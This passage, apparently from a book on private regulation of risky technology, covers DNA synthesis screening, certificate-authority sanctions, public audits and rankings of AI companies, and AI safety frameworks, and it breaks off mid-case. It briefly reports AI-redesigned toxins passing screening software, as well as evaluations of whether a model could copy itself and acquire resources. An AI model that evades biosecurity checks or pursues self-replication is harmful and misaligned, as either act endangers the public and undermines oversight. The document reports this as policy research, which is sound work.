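At a meeting in Berkeley in 2006, synthetic biologists decided against a code of conduct that Stephen Maurer had drafted, according to a New Scientist article quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Stephen M. Maurer, J.D*. Maurer had more success with DNA suppliers. Five German companies formed a trade group, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), in April 2007, and he helped it write a code. His theory of private power grew partly out of these projects.

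Lok reported in *Gene-makers put forward security standards* that, under the code, a flagged order should be "assessed by a molecular biologist or similar subject matter expert". Reviewing some orders could take a biologist with a PhD up to two hours. Maurer calls this a significant burden when the average order was worth only $10,000. If the biologist cost $100 an hour, a two-hour review would cost 2 per cent of the order's price.

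In mid-2009 the two largest DNA suppliers, DNA2.0 of California and GENEART of Germany, proposed replacing biologists' review of orders with software that would check each order against a regularly updated list of dangerous sequences. This would be faster and cheaper, but it would catch less than the methods many companies already used. *Nature* reported that a "standards war" had broken out.

The two companies had backed off by September, and in November the IASB finished its code, which required review by a human expert, at a workshop in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Two weeks later GENEART, DNA2.0, Blue Heron and two other large suppliers launched the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* put the five companies' combined share of the world's capacity at about 80 per cent. The consortium's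 protocol also required a human expert and differed from the IASB's code only in minor details.

Customers explain part of this result. The drug company AstraZeneca, one of the industry's biggest buyers, attended the IASB's workshop and plainly wanted suppliers to regulate themselves, though it avoided saying how much they should do. Two large Chinese companies soon promised to follow the code, presumably to keep their access to Western buyers. It also helped that the winning standard was not very demanding for the firms that mattered. GENEART and Blue Heron both told Lok that their practices were already close to the code.

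The large firms won control of the rules. The IASB had drafted its code in the open and left technical details to a group of experts. Some large firms objected that these experts would not answer to them. The IGSC wrote its protocol in private, and only members could change it. Smaller suppliers worried that nobody would consider their interests.

On November 27, 2009, the US government published voluntary draft guidance that relied on software to judge DNA sequences. Maurer blames heavy lobbying by American firms. *Double-Edged DNA* gives a more innocent reason, that officials mainly wanted to stop people from getting around existing controls on listed pathogens. Executives then began to argue that they were already doing more than the government wanted, and talks about stricter private standards essentially stopped.

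### What happened when outsiders tested the screening

The consortium's protocol was specific enough to show whether a member had broken it. Members had to screen the full sequence of every order and refuse any that encoded a complete infectious virus or working toxin on the American list of dangerous agents. If an order only resembled part of a pathogen, an expert had to review both the order and the customer. Members had to refuse suspicious orders, report them to the police, and keep records for eight years.

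For years, most of the evidence that suppliers were screening came from the suppliers themselves. Carter and DiEuliis spoke to 37 people from the industry for *Synthetic Biology Industry Practices and Opportunities for Biosecurity* and reported in 2019 that many, but not all, companies selling synthetic biology tools screened their customers. The IASB had once considered testing its members with fake orders.

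In October 2023, with the FBI's approval, Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed over 50 million people, from 38 DNA suppliers. The person placing the orders used a pseudonym, had no connection to influenza research, and claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments. Thirty-six suppliers shipped DNA. Esvelt (2024) told a Senate committee that this was enough DNA to make the virus three times over.

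According to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024), 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test (92 per cent) shipped the DNA, as did 24 of the 25 other suppliers (96 per cent), so membership made no visible difference. Only one company in the test noticed the hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval.

The members may have screened orders as they said they did. The orders were lightly disguised, according to the MIT team's summary quoted by UNMC, so a company could have run its software faithfully and detected nothing. Esvelt did not put all the blame on suppliers. The customer checks are harder to excuse, because the delivery address was an office with no laboratory.

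A study from October 2025 tested only the screening software. Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, with colleagues mostly from DNA suppliers, makers of screening tools and biosecurity groups, used AI to redesign 72 toxins and other dangerous proteins, producing more than 70,000 variants on a computer. They ran the matching DNA sequences through four screening tools, and many passed. The team told the tools' makers before publishing, as software researchers do when they find a vulnerability. After the makers improved them, the tools caught on average 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unclear how many of the variants would have been harmful.

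In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) then tried four improved tools on shorter pieces of such sequences. Two reliably detected pieces only 50 letters long, and the other two did better after an upgrade. Horvitz still thinks the field urgently needs other ways to screen, since AI design tools will keep improving.

Even with better software, a supplier can choose not to spend time checking its customers. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that as DNA gets cheaper, screening takes up a growing share of costs. A $200 review is 2 per cent of a $10,000 order but 20 per cent of a $1,000 one. A supplier that skips the review can charge less, which is the free-rider problem again. This helps explain why, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), many companies want the government to make screening mandatory,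 because that would put the same burden on their competitors.

### What the law requires in late 2026

American law still does not require every supplier to screen orders. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework telling scientists with federal life-science grants to buy only from suppliers that screen (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). A year later President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days after the order, Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) wrote to ask whether they had done so.

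The replacement policy came out on November 5, 2026, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its requirements. Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 letters or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Suppliers used to vouch for themselves, but NIST will now also test them by sending orders. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university.

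Like the gene-splicing rules of 1976, the policy is enforced through grant money, so it does not bind privately funded laboratories or suppliers that serve only them. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises in Chinese the reactions that three American scientists gave in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part. Esvelt welcomed the policy and hoped it would push companies to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only inside the United States and that there are other ways to alter DNA.

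Congress could extend the duty to everyone. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in January. A House bill followed on August 31 and is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are considering requirements of their own. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules anyway to keep selling to American laboratories. The Chinese companies that signed up in 2009 apparently did so for the same reason.

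### What a certificate authority does

Browser makers have used their gatekeeping power much more forcefully. Someone who types in a bank's address needs to know that the reply comes from the bank. The browser therefore asks the site for a *certificate*, a digital document that ties the site's name to an encryption key. A *certificate authority* is an organisation, usually a company, that checks that an applicant controls the name before signing the certificate. Each browser relies on a list of authorities it accepts. If a site's certificate comes from anyone else, the visitor sees a full-page warning.

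Any authority on the list can vouch for almost any site, so one careless authority endangers everybody. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and produced more than 500 false certificates. Somebody used one of them to impersonate Google and spy on people in Iran. The spying came to light after an Iranian user asked on a Google forum about a strange browser warning. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

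Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. An authority sends each new certificate to a log, and the log returns a signed receipt. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack receipts. A log's operator cannot delete an entry undetected, because every entry affects a mathematical fingerprint of the whole log, and outsiders keep copies of earlier fingerprints. Anyone can search the logs, so website owners can check for certificates they never requested.

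Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, runs a public mailing list and a public bug tracker where anyone can report a faulty certificate and question the authority that issued it. Mozilla expects the authority to explain publicly what went wrong, how many other certificates have the same fault, and what it will change.

### How Symantec lost the browsers' trust

Symantec, an American security company, was one of the largest certificate authorities. In September 2015 Google found in the logs that a Symantec brand had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec said that employees had made it for a test, and it reported 23 such certificates. Google quickly found more, so Symantec searched again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for website names that nobody had registered. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016 onward.

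The case that ended Symantec's certificate business began with one man searching those logs:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 19, 2017 | Andrew Ayer, who runs a small certificate company, reports more than 100 suspect Symantec certificates on Mozilla's list |
| March 23, 2017 | Chrome's engineers propose to withdraw trust in stages, and say the problem affects at least 30,000 certificates |
| Late July 2017 | Chrome settles its timetable |
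| August 2, 2017 | Symantec agrees to sell the business to a competitor, DigiCert, for about $950 million and a stake in DigiCert |
| April 2018 | Chrome rejects Symantec certificates issued before June 2016 |
| October 2018 | Chrome rejects the remaining certificates from Symantec's old system |

Symantec protested that only 127 certificates were faulty and that nobody had come to harm. Google's figure was higher because it included every certificate approved by the partner companies that Symantec had let check some applicants. Symantec had supervised those partners too poorly for anyone to rely on their checks.

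The last step came 21 months after Ayer's message, whereas browsers had dropped DigiNotar within days. Symantec had issued over 30 per cent of the web's valid certificates in 2015, according to Chrome's engineers, and an abrupt ban would have put warnings on a large part of the internet. Mozilla postponed its own final step from October to December 2018 because more than 1 per cent of the million most popular sites had not yet switched. As with disclosure deadlines, some of the burden fell on bystanders, as thousands of website owners had to replace certificates they had bought in good faith.

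Entrust, another long-established authority, lost its place in 2024 over a smaller fault that it handled badly. In March it acknowledged that about 26,000 certificates lacked a link that the rules required. Hardly anyone thought the missing link put users in danger. But the rules gave Entrust five days to cancel faulty certificates, and it refused at first because its customers would have had to replace them in a hurry. People on Mozilla's bug tracker questioned Entrust for weeks and brought up its earlier promises to do better.

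On June 27, 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates that autumn, citing six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments. Mozilla made a similar decision soon afterwards. Existing certificates worked until they expired, so this sanction disrupted websites less than the one against Symantec. Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo, in January 2025.

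A certificate authority has little recourse against such a decision. Roughly two-thirds of web users browse with Chrome, so no website wants a certificate that Chrome rejects, and Google can end an authority's business on its own. Google also runs a certificate authority, so it has a conflict of interest. The best safeguard is that the evidence is public. Anyone who suspected Google of inventing a pretext could have read Entrust's answers, and Mozilla reached the same conclusion from them.

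### Why browsers enforce their rules better

| | DNA suppliers | Certificate authorities |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can see a breach** | The supplier itself, or someone who sends a secret test order | Anyone who searches the logs |
| **Who can punish it** | Large customers and, from 2027, federal funders | Each browser maker on its own |
| **What punishment costs the punisher** | A cheaper or more convenient supplier | Complaints from users and website owners |
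| **What happens to firms outside the club** | They can sell to anyone who doesn't ask about screening | They can't sell a usable certificate to a public website |

The last row matters most because a DNA company can ignore the consortium and still make a living, and it saves the cost of the biologist. *Double-Edged DNA* argued that a single supplier outside the system reduces security everywhere, while IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that screening by roughly 80 per cent of suppliers would meaningfully reduce the risk, provided that would-be attackers can't tell which ones screen. But 12 of the 13 consortium members shipped in Esvelt's test, so counting the companies that say they screen is not much use.

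DNA suppliers can't simply copy the public logs of website certificates. Websites already show their certificates to every visitor, but a DNA order may reveal a drug company's next product, and a public list of dangerous sequences would itself be a hazard. Secret test orders are the nearest substitute. In *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists, planned a series of these orders for 2024 and 2025, using different kinds of customers and sequences. NIST's tests should add a penalty, which Esvelt's lacked.

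### Who could refuse service to AI builders?

AI companies also depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips they use, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out much of the computing power. None of these suppliers is known to have cut off a leading AI company over its safety practices.

Nvidia has withheld its best chips from Chinese customers because American export rules required it to, and it has argued publicly against tighter rules. In August 2025 it opposed proposals to build "kill switches" into its chips, saying that hackers could exploit them. Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so refusing to supply them would hurt both its sales and its investments.

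Cloud companies can refuse service, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it cut off some of an Israeli intelligence unit's services. But the unit was one customer among many, not an AI company on which Microsoft's own plans depended. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic, whereas a browser maker has no comparable stake in the certificate authorities it judges.

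Big customers can press builders to add safeguards or to drop them. In 2026 the Pentagon used its buying power against Anthropic, which lost business for keeping its limits on how the military could use its models.

Insurers once made American manufacturers get their products tested, and some people hope they will do the same for AI. But by November 2025 several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims arising from AI. An exclusion could make a business more careful about using a chatbot, but it puts much less pressure on the company that built the chatbot, especially one rich enough to pay its own claims.

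Investors have used their power over an AI builder most openly. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, investors joined most of the staff in pressing for his return, and he was back within five days. In October 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that let them ask for the money back if it did not restructure within two years. Japan's SoftBank then promised up to $40 billion, but could cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, removing the cap on investors' profits as they had asked.

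## Auditing and ranking companies in public

Outsiders without a gatekeeper on their side can still try to embarrass companies over poor safety. An *audit* here means testing a product or comparing a company's conduct with a standard. A ranking puts the results for several companies side by side, so each can see which rivals did better. Outsiders can do either without a company's permission if the product is on sale or the evidence is public.

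Most scorers follow roughly the same steps:

1. They choose indicators, which are questions narrow enough to answer, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws.
2. They gather evidence from tests, published documents or a questionnaire.
3. They score each company and decide how much each indicator counts.
4. They show the companies their results and correct mistakes.
5. They publish the scores with the companies' names.
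6. They repeat the exercise later to see who has changed.

A bad grade, like a fine, deters a company from dropping a safeguard only if the company would lose more in customers, recruits or goodwill than it would save.

### Naming the companies whose software misread faces

The best test of whether public auditing works began in 2017, when Joy Buolamwini of MIT and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru examined commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The usual test collections could hide a program's mistakes, because some were more than three-quarters male and only about 5 per cent darker-skinned. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection from pictures of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. About 45 per cent of the faces were female and 46 per cent had darker skin.

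*Gender Shades* tested how well services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, classified gender in photographs. All three made hardly any mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified between 21 and 35 per cent of darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the paper to the companies on December 19, 2017, with the companies' names removed, and published it with the names in February 2018. They modelled this procedure on the coordinated disclosure of software flaws.

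In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on the same three services in August 2018 and added two more companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | The same, August 2018 | Error on all faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
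| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies released new versions within about six months of receiving the results. IBM took 66 days, Microsoft 189 and Face++ 190.

The comparison is limited because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved just as fast from a worse start. Five companies is also a very small sample, and Kairos had publicly responded to the first study, so the audit had affected it too. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, and the programs improved most for the people they had served worst. The companies probably would not have made all these changes without the audit.

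Several things made success easier here than usual. The audit named competitors together, so a company that did nothing would look bad next to one that had fixed its product. The companies also had to give up very little. The fix seems to have consisted largely of using more varied training photographs, and it made the products better for everyone. Microsoft's error rate on all faces, for example, fell from 6.2 to 0.5 per cent.

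The auditors could also check companies' reported results independently. IBM reported that the new version of its software misclassified only 3.5 per cent of darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the error rate that Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99 per cent.

The improvement may have been narrow, though. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups on guessing a person's sex, the task on which auditors had publicly tested them. It warned that audits may encourage companies to fix only what auditors measure. A 2019 federal study of 189 face-recognition programs tested a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program. IBM's effort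 to do better also created a new problem, because the company built a more diverse collection of faces from Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to be in it.

### From better accuracy to limits on police sales

Many campaigners opposed police use of face recognition, however accurate it was. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union found that Amazon's software, Rekognition, wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon shareholders cited Gender Shades in a letter asking the company to stop selling the software to police.

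Amazon held out until June 2020, after the police killing of George Floyd set off protests across the United States. IBM told Congress that it would stop selling face recognition, and days later Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use. Amazon said it hoped the year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules" (Fortune, 2020). Microsoft said it would not sell to police departments until there was a federal law. The protests explain the timing much better than the audits, which had given critics their evidence two years earlier.

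In May 2021 Amazon extended its pause on police use of its facial recognition software "until further notice" (Reuters, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*, 2021). Common Dreams (2021) noted that Amazon gave no reason.

It is hard to tell how well the pause has held, because outsiders cannot see a cloud company's customer list and have had to rely on leaks, lawsuits and official disclosures. After the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Amazon told Computer Weekly that it had not relaxed the moratorium. It said the moratorium covered police departments' use of the "face comparison feature" in criminal investigations, and added that Rekognition has many other features. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* covered a lawsuit in Britain in which a former employee, Charles Forrest, alleged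 that Amazon had sold the service to British police. Amazon denied it, and said in June 2024 that it was still keeping the moratorium.

Microsoft limits police use of face recognition through its contracts with customers. The April 2025 version of its code of conduct for AI services bans face recognition "by or for" state or local police in the United States. The ban does not mention federal agencies. A narrower rule for police elsewhere bans identifying people in real time through mobile cameras, such as body cameras.

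The two promises may have done little to reduce police use of face recognition. The journalist Joseph Pisani pointed out in 2021 that most police departments bought it from lesser-known firms. Those firms had less reputation to protect and could take customers the big companies turned away, much as Palantir took over Project Maven from Google.

### Scoring what AI companies disclose

Gender Shades required only a set of photographs and an ordinary customer account. Much of what people want to know about an AI company can't be observed from outside, so later scorers began by examining how much the companies would disclose.

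Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. A *foundation model* is a large general-purpose model that companies use to build products such as chatbots. The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. They cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, the model itself, and how people use it.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of evidence |
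|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents that the researchers found |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that the companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, the researchers' own search for six |

The rise in scores in 2024 suggested that public scoring was working, though some of it came from the new method, which let companies publish answers in their report to the index instead of hoping that a researcher would find them. The answers were often new. On average, companies disclosed information on about 17 indicators that they had not made public before, including how much computing power they had used. Other disclosures were easy to make. Several companies, for example, cleared up doubts about the workers who produce training data by explaining that they used no such workers.

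A year and a half later, most of the gain had gone. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report that Mistral's score fell 37 points, Meta's 29 and OpenAI's 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost 6 or less. The drop in the average exaggerates the change. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers made several indicators stricter and added companies that scored very badly, such as xAI with 14.

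Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model, and the resulting carbon emissions, but in 2025 it did not. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from the highest score in 2023 to the lowest in 2025. Tougher questions alone don't easily explain why Meta lost half its points while Amazon lost only two.

The three most open companies in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which perhaps ask more questions than people who use a chatbot at home. The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid embarrassingly low scores but have little reason to aim for high ones. Stanford HAI similarly concludes that disclosure depends mostly on how much each company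 chooses to care about it. If so, the index pushes the biggest companies to disclose only a modest minimum.

### Scoring promises to governments

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined in 2024. The government set up no system to check whether the companies kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed the companies themselves. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

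The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent. The companies did worst on securing *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to obtain the model. The average score in this area was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

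A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent security that it never described publicly would get the same score as one with none. Companies also have a better excuse for silence about security than about any other subject, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that at least one company had met each of the security indicators, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves.

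The scoring was generous elsewhere. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, in many cases because they had no models that made either. All 16 got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government consortium. Meta got its child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. The 52 per cent figure could therefore be too low or too high as a measure of promises kept.

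The study also can't show whether the promises made a difference. A company may have tested its models for dangerous abilities because of its promise to the White House, or it may have planned to do so anyway. Researchers were able to study the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme by comparing members with similar plants outside it, but nearly all the important American AI companies had signed, which left few others to compare them with.

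The promises that 16 companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 were easier to check in one respect, because they had a deadline. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each also promised to set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds.

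The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit that has also accused individual companies of breaking their frameworks, published a tracker as the deadline passed. It found that ten of the 16 companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Anyone could check whether a document existed, though the quality grades involved a good deal of opinion.

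The Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was one of the signatories. In July 2026, about 17 months after the deadline, another scorer reported that the company still had not published a framework.

Two smaller efforts similarly focus on safety. AI Lab Watch, a website, has scored laboratories on what they do to avert extreme risks, and the French non-profit SaferAI rates how well companies manage risk. Wang and colleagues, who mention AI Lab Watch among many attempts to assess AI companies, observe that outside assessors repeatedly struggle because they can't see what companies do internally.

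### Grading safety as a whole

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, was the scorer that reported on Z.ai. It has published report cards on AI companies since late 2024. For its July 2026 edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They used public evidence up to June 3 and a questionnaire the institute had sent to each company. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

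| Company | Grade | Score | Answered the questionnaire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The letters make some small differences look large. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and only 0.01 points separate fifth place from sixth.

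Some of the order also depends on what a reader thinks is important. The institute's category grades for Z.ai and xAI are a good example:

| Category | Z.ai | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F (0) | D- (0.7) |
| Current harms | C- (1.7) | F (0) |
| Safety frameworks | D- (0.7) | D (1.0) |
| Existential safety | F (0) | F (0) |
| Governance and accountability | F (0) | F (0) |
| Information sharing | D (1.0) | D (1.0) |
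| **Average, all six equal** | **0.57** | **0.45** |
| **Average without current harms** | **0.34** | **0.54** |

If all six categories count equally, Z.ai ranks above xAI. If a reader leaves out current harms to focus on future catastrophes, xAI ranks higher. The order switches when current harms count for a little under three-fifths as much as each of the other categories. Both weightings are defensible, and the order depends on which one the reader chooses. The published scores are not simple averages of these letter grades, and the reviewers had discretion over the weights.

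Anthropic's first place is much more secure, because its letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every category, so no weighting of those letters could put OpenAI ahead. Its overall grade is still only a C+, and no company got above a D+ for existential safety, which concerns keeping control of very powerful AI.

Mistral objected to the whole approach, telling Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights for anyone to use. It argued that its customers decide how to adapt a model and can add the safety controls they need, and that outsiders can examine an open model. The objection has some merit if a reviewer compares Mistral's bare model with a rival's finished chatbot. But a company can release its weights and still publish a safety framework, explain who has the power to stop a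 launch, and answer a questionnaire. The Stanford index awards a point for open weights and found that open developers were more transparent on average, yet Mistral was among its three lowest scorers too.

The reviewers are not neutral. Axios noted that several of them, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, are well known for their worries about advanced AI. Russell signed the pause letter, and Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment the institute published with the results. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute has called for a ban on superintelligence. A company that thinks it can build superintelligence safely is unlikely to get a good mark for existential safety from this panel.

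Strict reviewers would lower every grade without necessarily changing the order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the F's. The Future of Life Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the seven reviewers broadly agreed or whether one or two harsh ones lowered a company's grade.

### Better conduct or better paperwork?

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the index was already affecting companies' internal discussions. He also said that more than half of them now answer the questionnaire, though hardly any were interested at first. The response rate is easy to check, but it only measures disclosure. The effect on internal discussions may be real, but Tegmark has a strong reason to believe in it because he chairs the institute.

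The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to certain dangers. The reviewers complained of "moving goalposts", and the institute advised Anthropic to reverse the change to its pledge. But Anthropic kept its first place and the C+ it had received the previous winter. A ranking only compares companies with each other, so none of them loses its place if they all weaken their pledges together.

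Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks before the July edition. The institute linked this to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, which is a more convincing explanation than bad grades. Z.ai and Mistral had both signed the Seoul promises and been graded in public since, but the institute was still asking each of them for a full framework.

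Gender Shades is the clearest case of a public score that led to a change in a product, but companies gave up little to make the fix. An AI company that postpones a model may lose months to its competitors, so a poor grade would have to do much more damage to make a delay worthwhile.

Scores can still matter indirectly when other people use them. Members of Congress, shareholders and civil rights groups cited Gender Shades in their own campaigns. According to Wan and colleagues, the 2023 transparency index contributed to the EU AI Act's transparency rules for general-purpose models. A legislator who wants companies to disclose something can take the wording from an indicator and point to a company that already discloses it.

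When scorers rely on companies for information, a company can also change its score by cooperating more or less. The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may have earned them better marks, and the published results don't show which explanation is right. Wan and colleagues found the same pattern in the transparency index, where companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. The easiest way for a company to improve a poor score may be to spend a few weeks writing. A company that has found something alarming in its own tests may be better off keeping quiet, unless the scorer gives enough credit for honesty.

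People who rate AI companies have nothing like the compulsory emissions reports that King and Lenox used to study chemical plants. They can test a released model, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, but they can't tell from outside whether an employee could steal the model's weights or whether an executive overruled the safety staff. Dario Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators the same access as employees would let them check. But those evaluators would need the company's permission to return, which would give them a reason to be lenient that Buolamwini and Gebru never had.

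## AI companies' safety frameworks, from published promise to legal duty

Since 2023 most of the leading AI companies have published a *safety framework*, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Outsiders have started to hold the companies to these policies. A company that gets a poor grade in a ranking can reply that the people who ranked it chose the wrong standard, but it can't easily say that about a policy it wrote itself.

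### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks centre on an *if-then commitment*, a promise to apply a stated safeguard, or to pause, once a model reaches a stated capability. Anthropic published the first well-known framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company adapted the policy's numbered levels from the biosafety levels used in biology laboratories.

One of Anthropic's commitments was to test whether a model could help people make weapons, repeating the tests during training each time the effective computing power behind the model had grown fourfold. If the tests suggested that the model could give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, for example, the company needed security strong enough to stop criminals from stealing the model's weights, and safeguards to keep users from getting that help. If these weren't ready, the company had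 to pause until they were.

A promise like this is easy to accept because it requires very little until a model crosses the threshold. Someone who expects no dangerous models for 20 years can agree to it as readily as someone who expects one next spring. The pause would also end for a known reason, unlike the one proposed in the 2023 pause letter.

Anthropic applied its rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its tests had not shown that the model crossed the weapons threshold, but they could no longer rule it out, so the company switched on the stricter safeguards. This is good evidence that a framework can change what a company does. But the safeguards were ready on the day of the release, so Anthropic never had to choose between launching the model and keeping its promise to pause.

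### From evaluators to companies

The idea behind these frameworks came largely from people who tested models. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit in Berkeley, checked whether the model could copy itself and acquire money and computers. It couldn't, but nobody had settled what OpenAI should do if a later model could. The team, which soon became a separate organisation called METR, helped develop the idea of responsible scaling. It published a general explanation of the idea a week after Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy.

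Holden Karnofsky, who had doubted the Singularity Institute's research in the 2011 phone call, helped design Anthropic's policy and later joined the company. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At the Seoul summit that same month, eight months after Anthropic published its policy, 16 companies promised governments that they would each publish a safety framework.

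Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that there was a reasonable case for letting companies go first, because they understood their systems best and ordinary regulation could not keep pace. It also helped that few models had come near a threshold, so most companies were promising to do something expensive on a date they could not foresee.

### When the rules became inconvenient

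Gallagher describes four cases in which a company's framework seemed to require something the company didn't do, or no longer wanted to promise. The evidence comes from the Midas Project, the watchdog that graded the Seoul promises. It campaigns for stricter rules and looks for breaches, so its cases aren't a measure of how often companies keep their promises. Gallagher does report how the companies defended themselves.

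In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had classified as "High" in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

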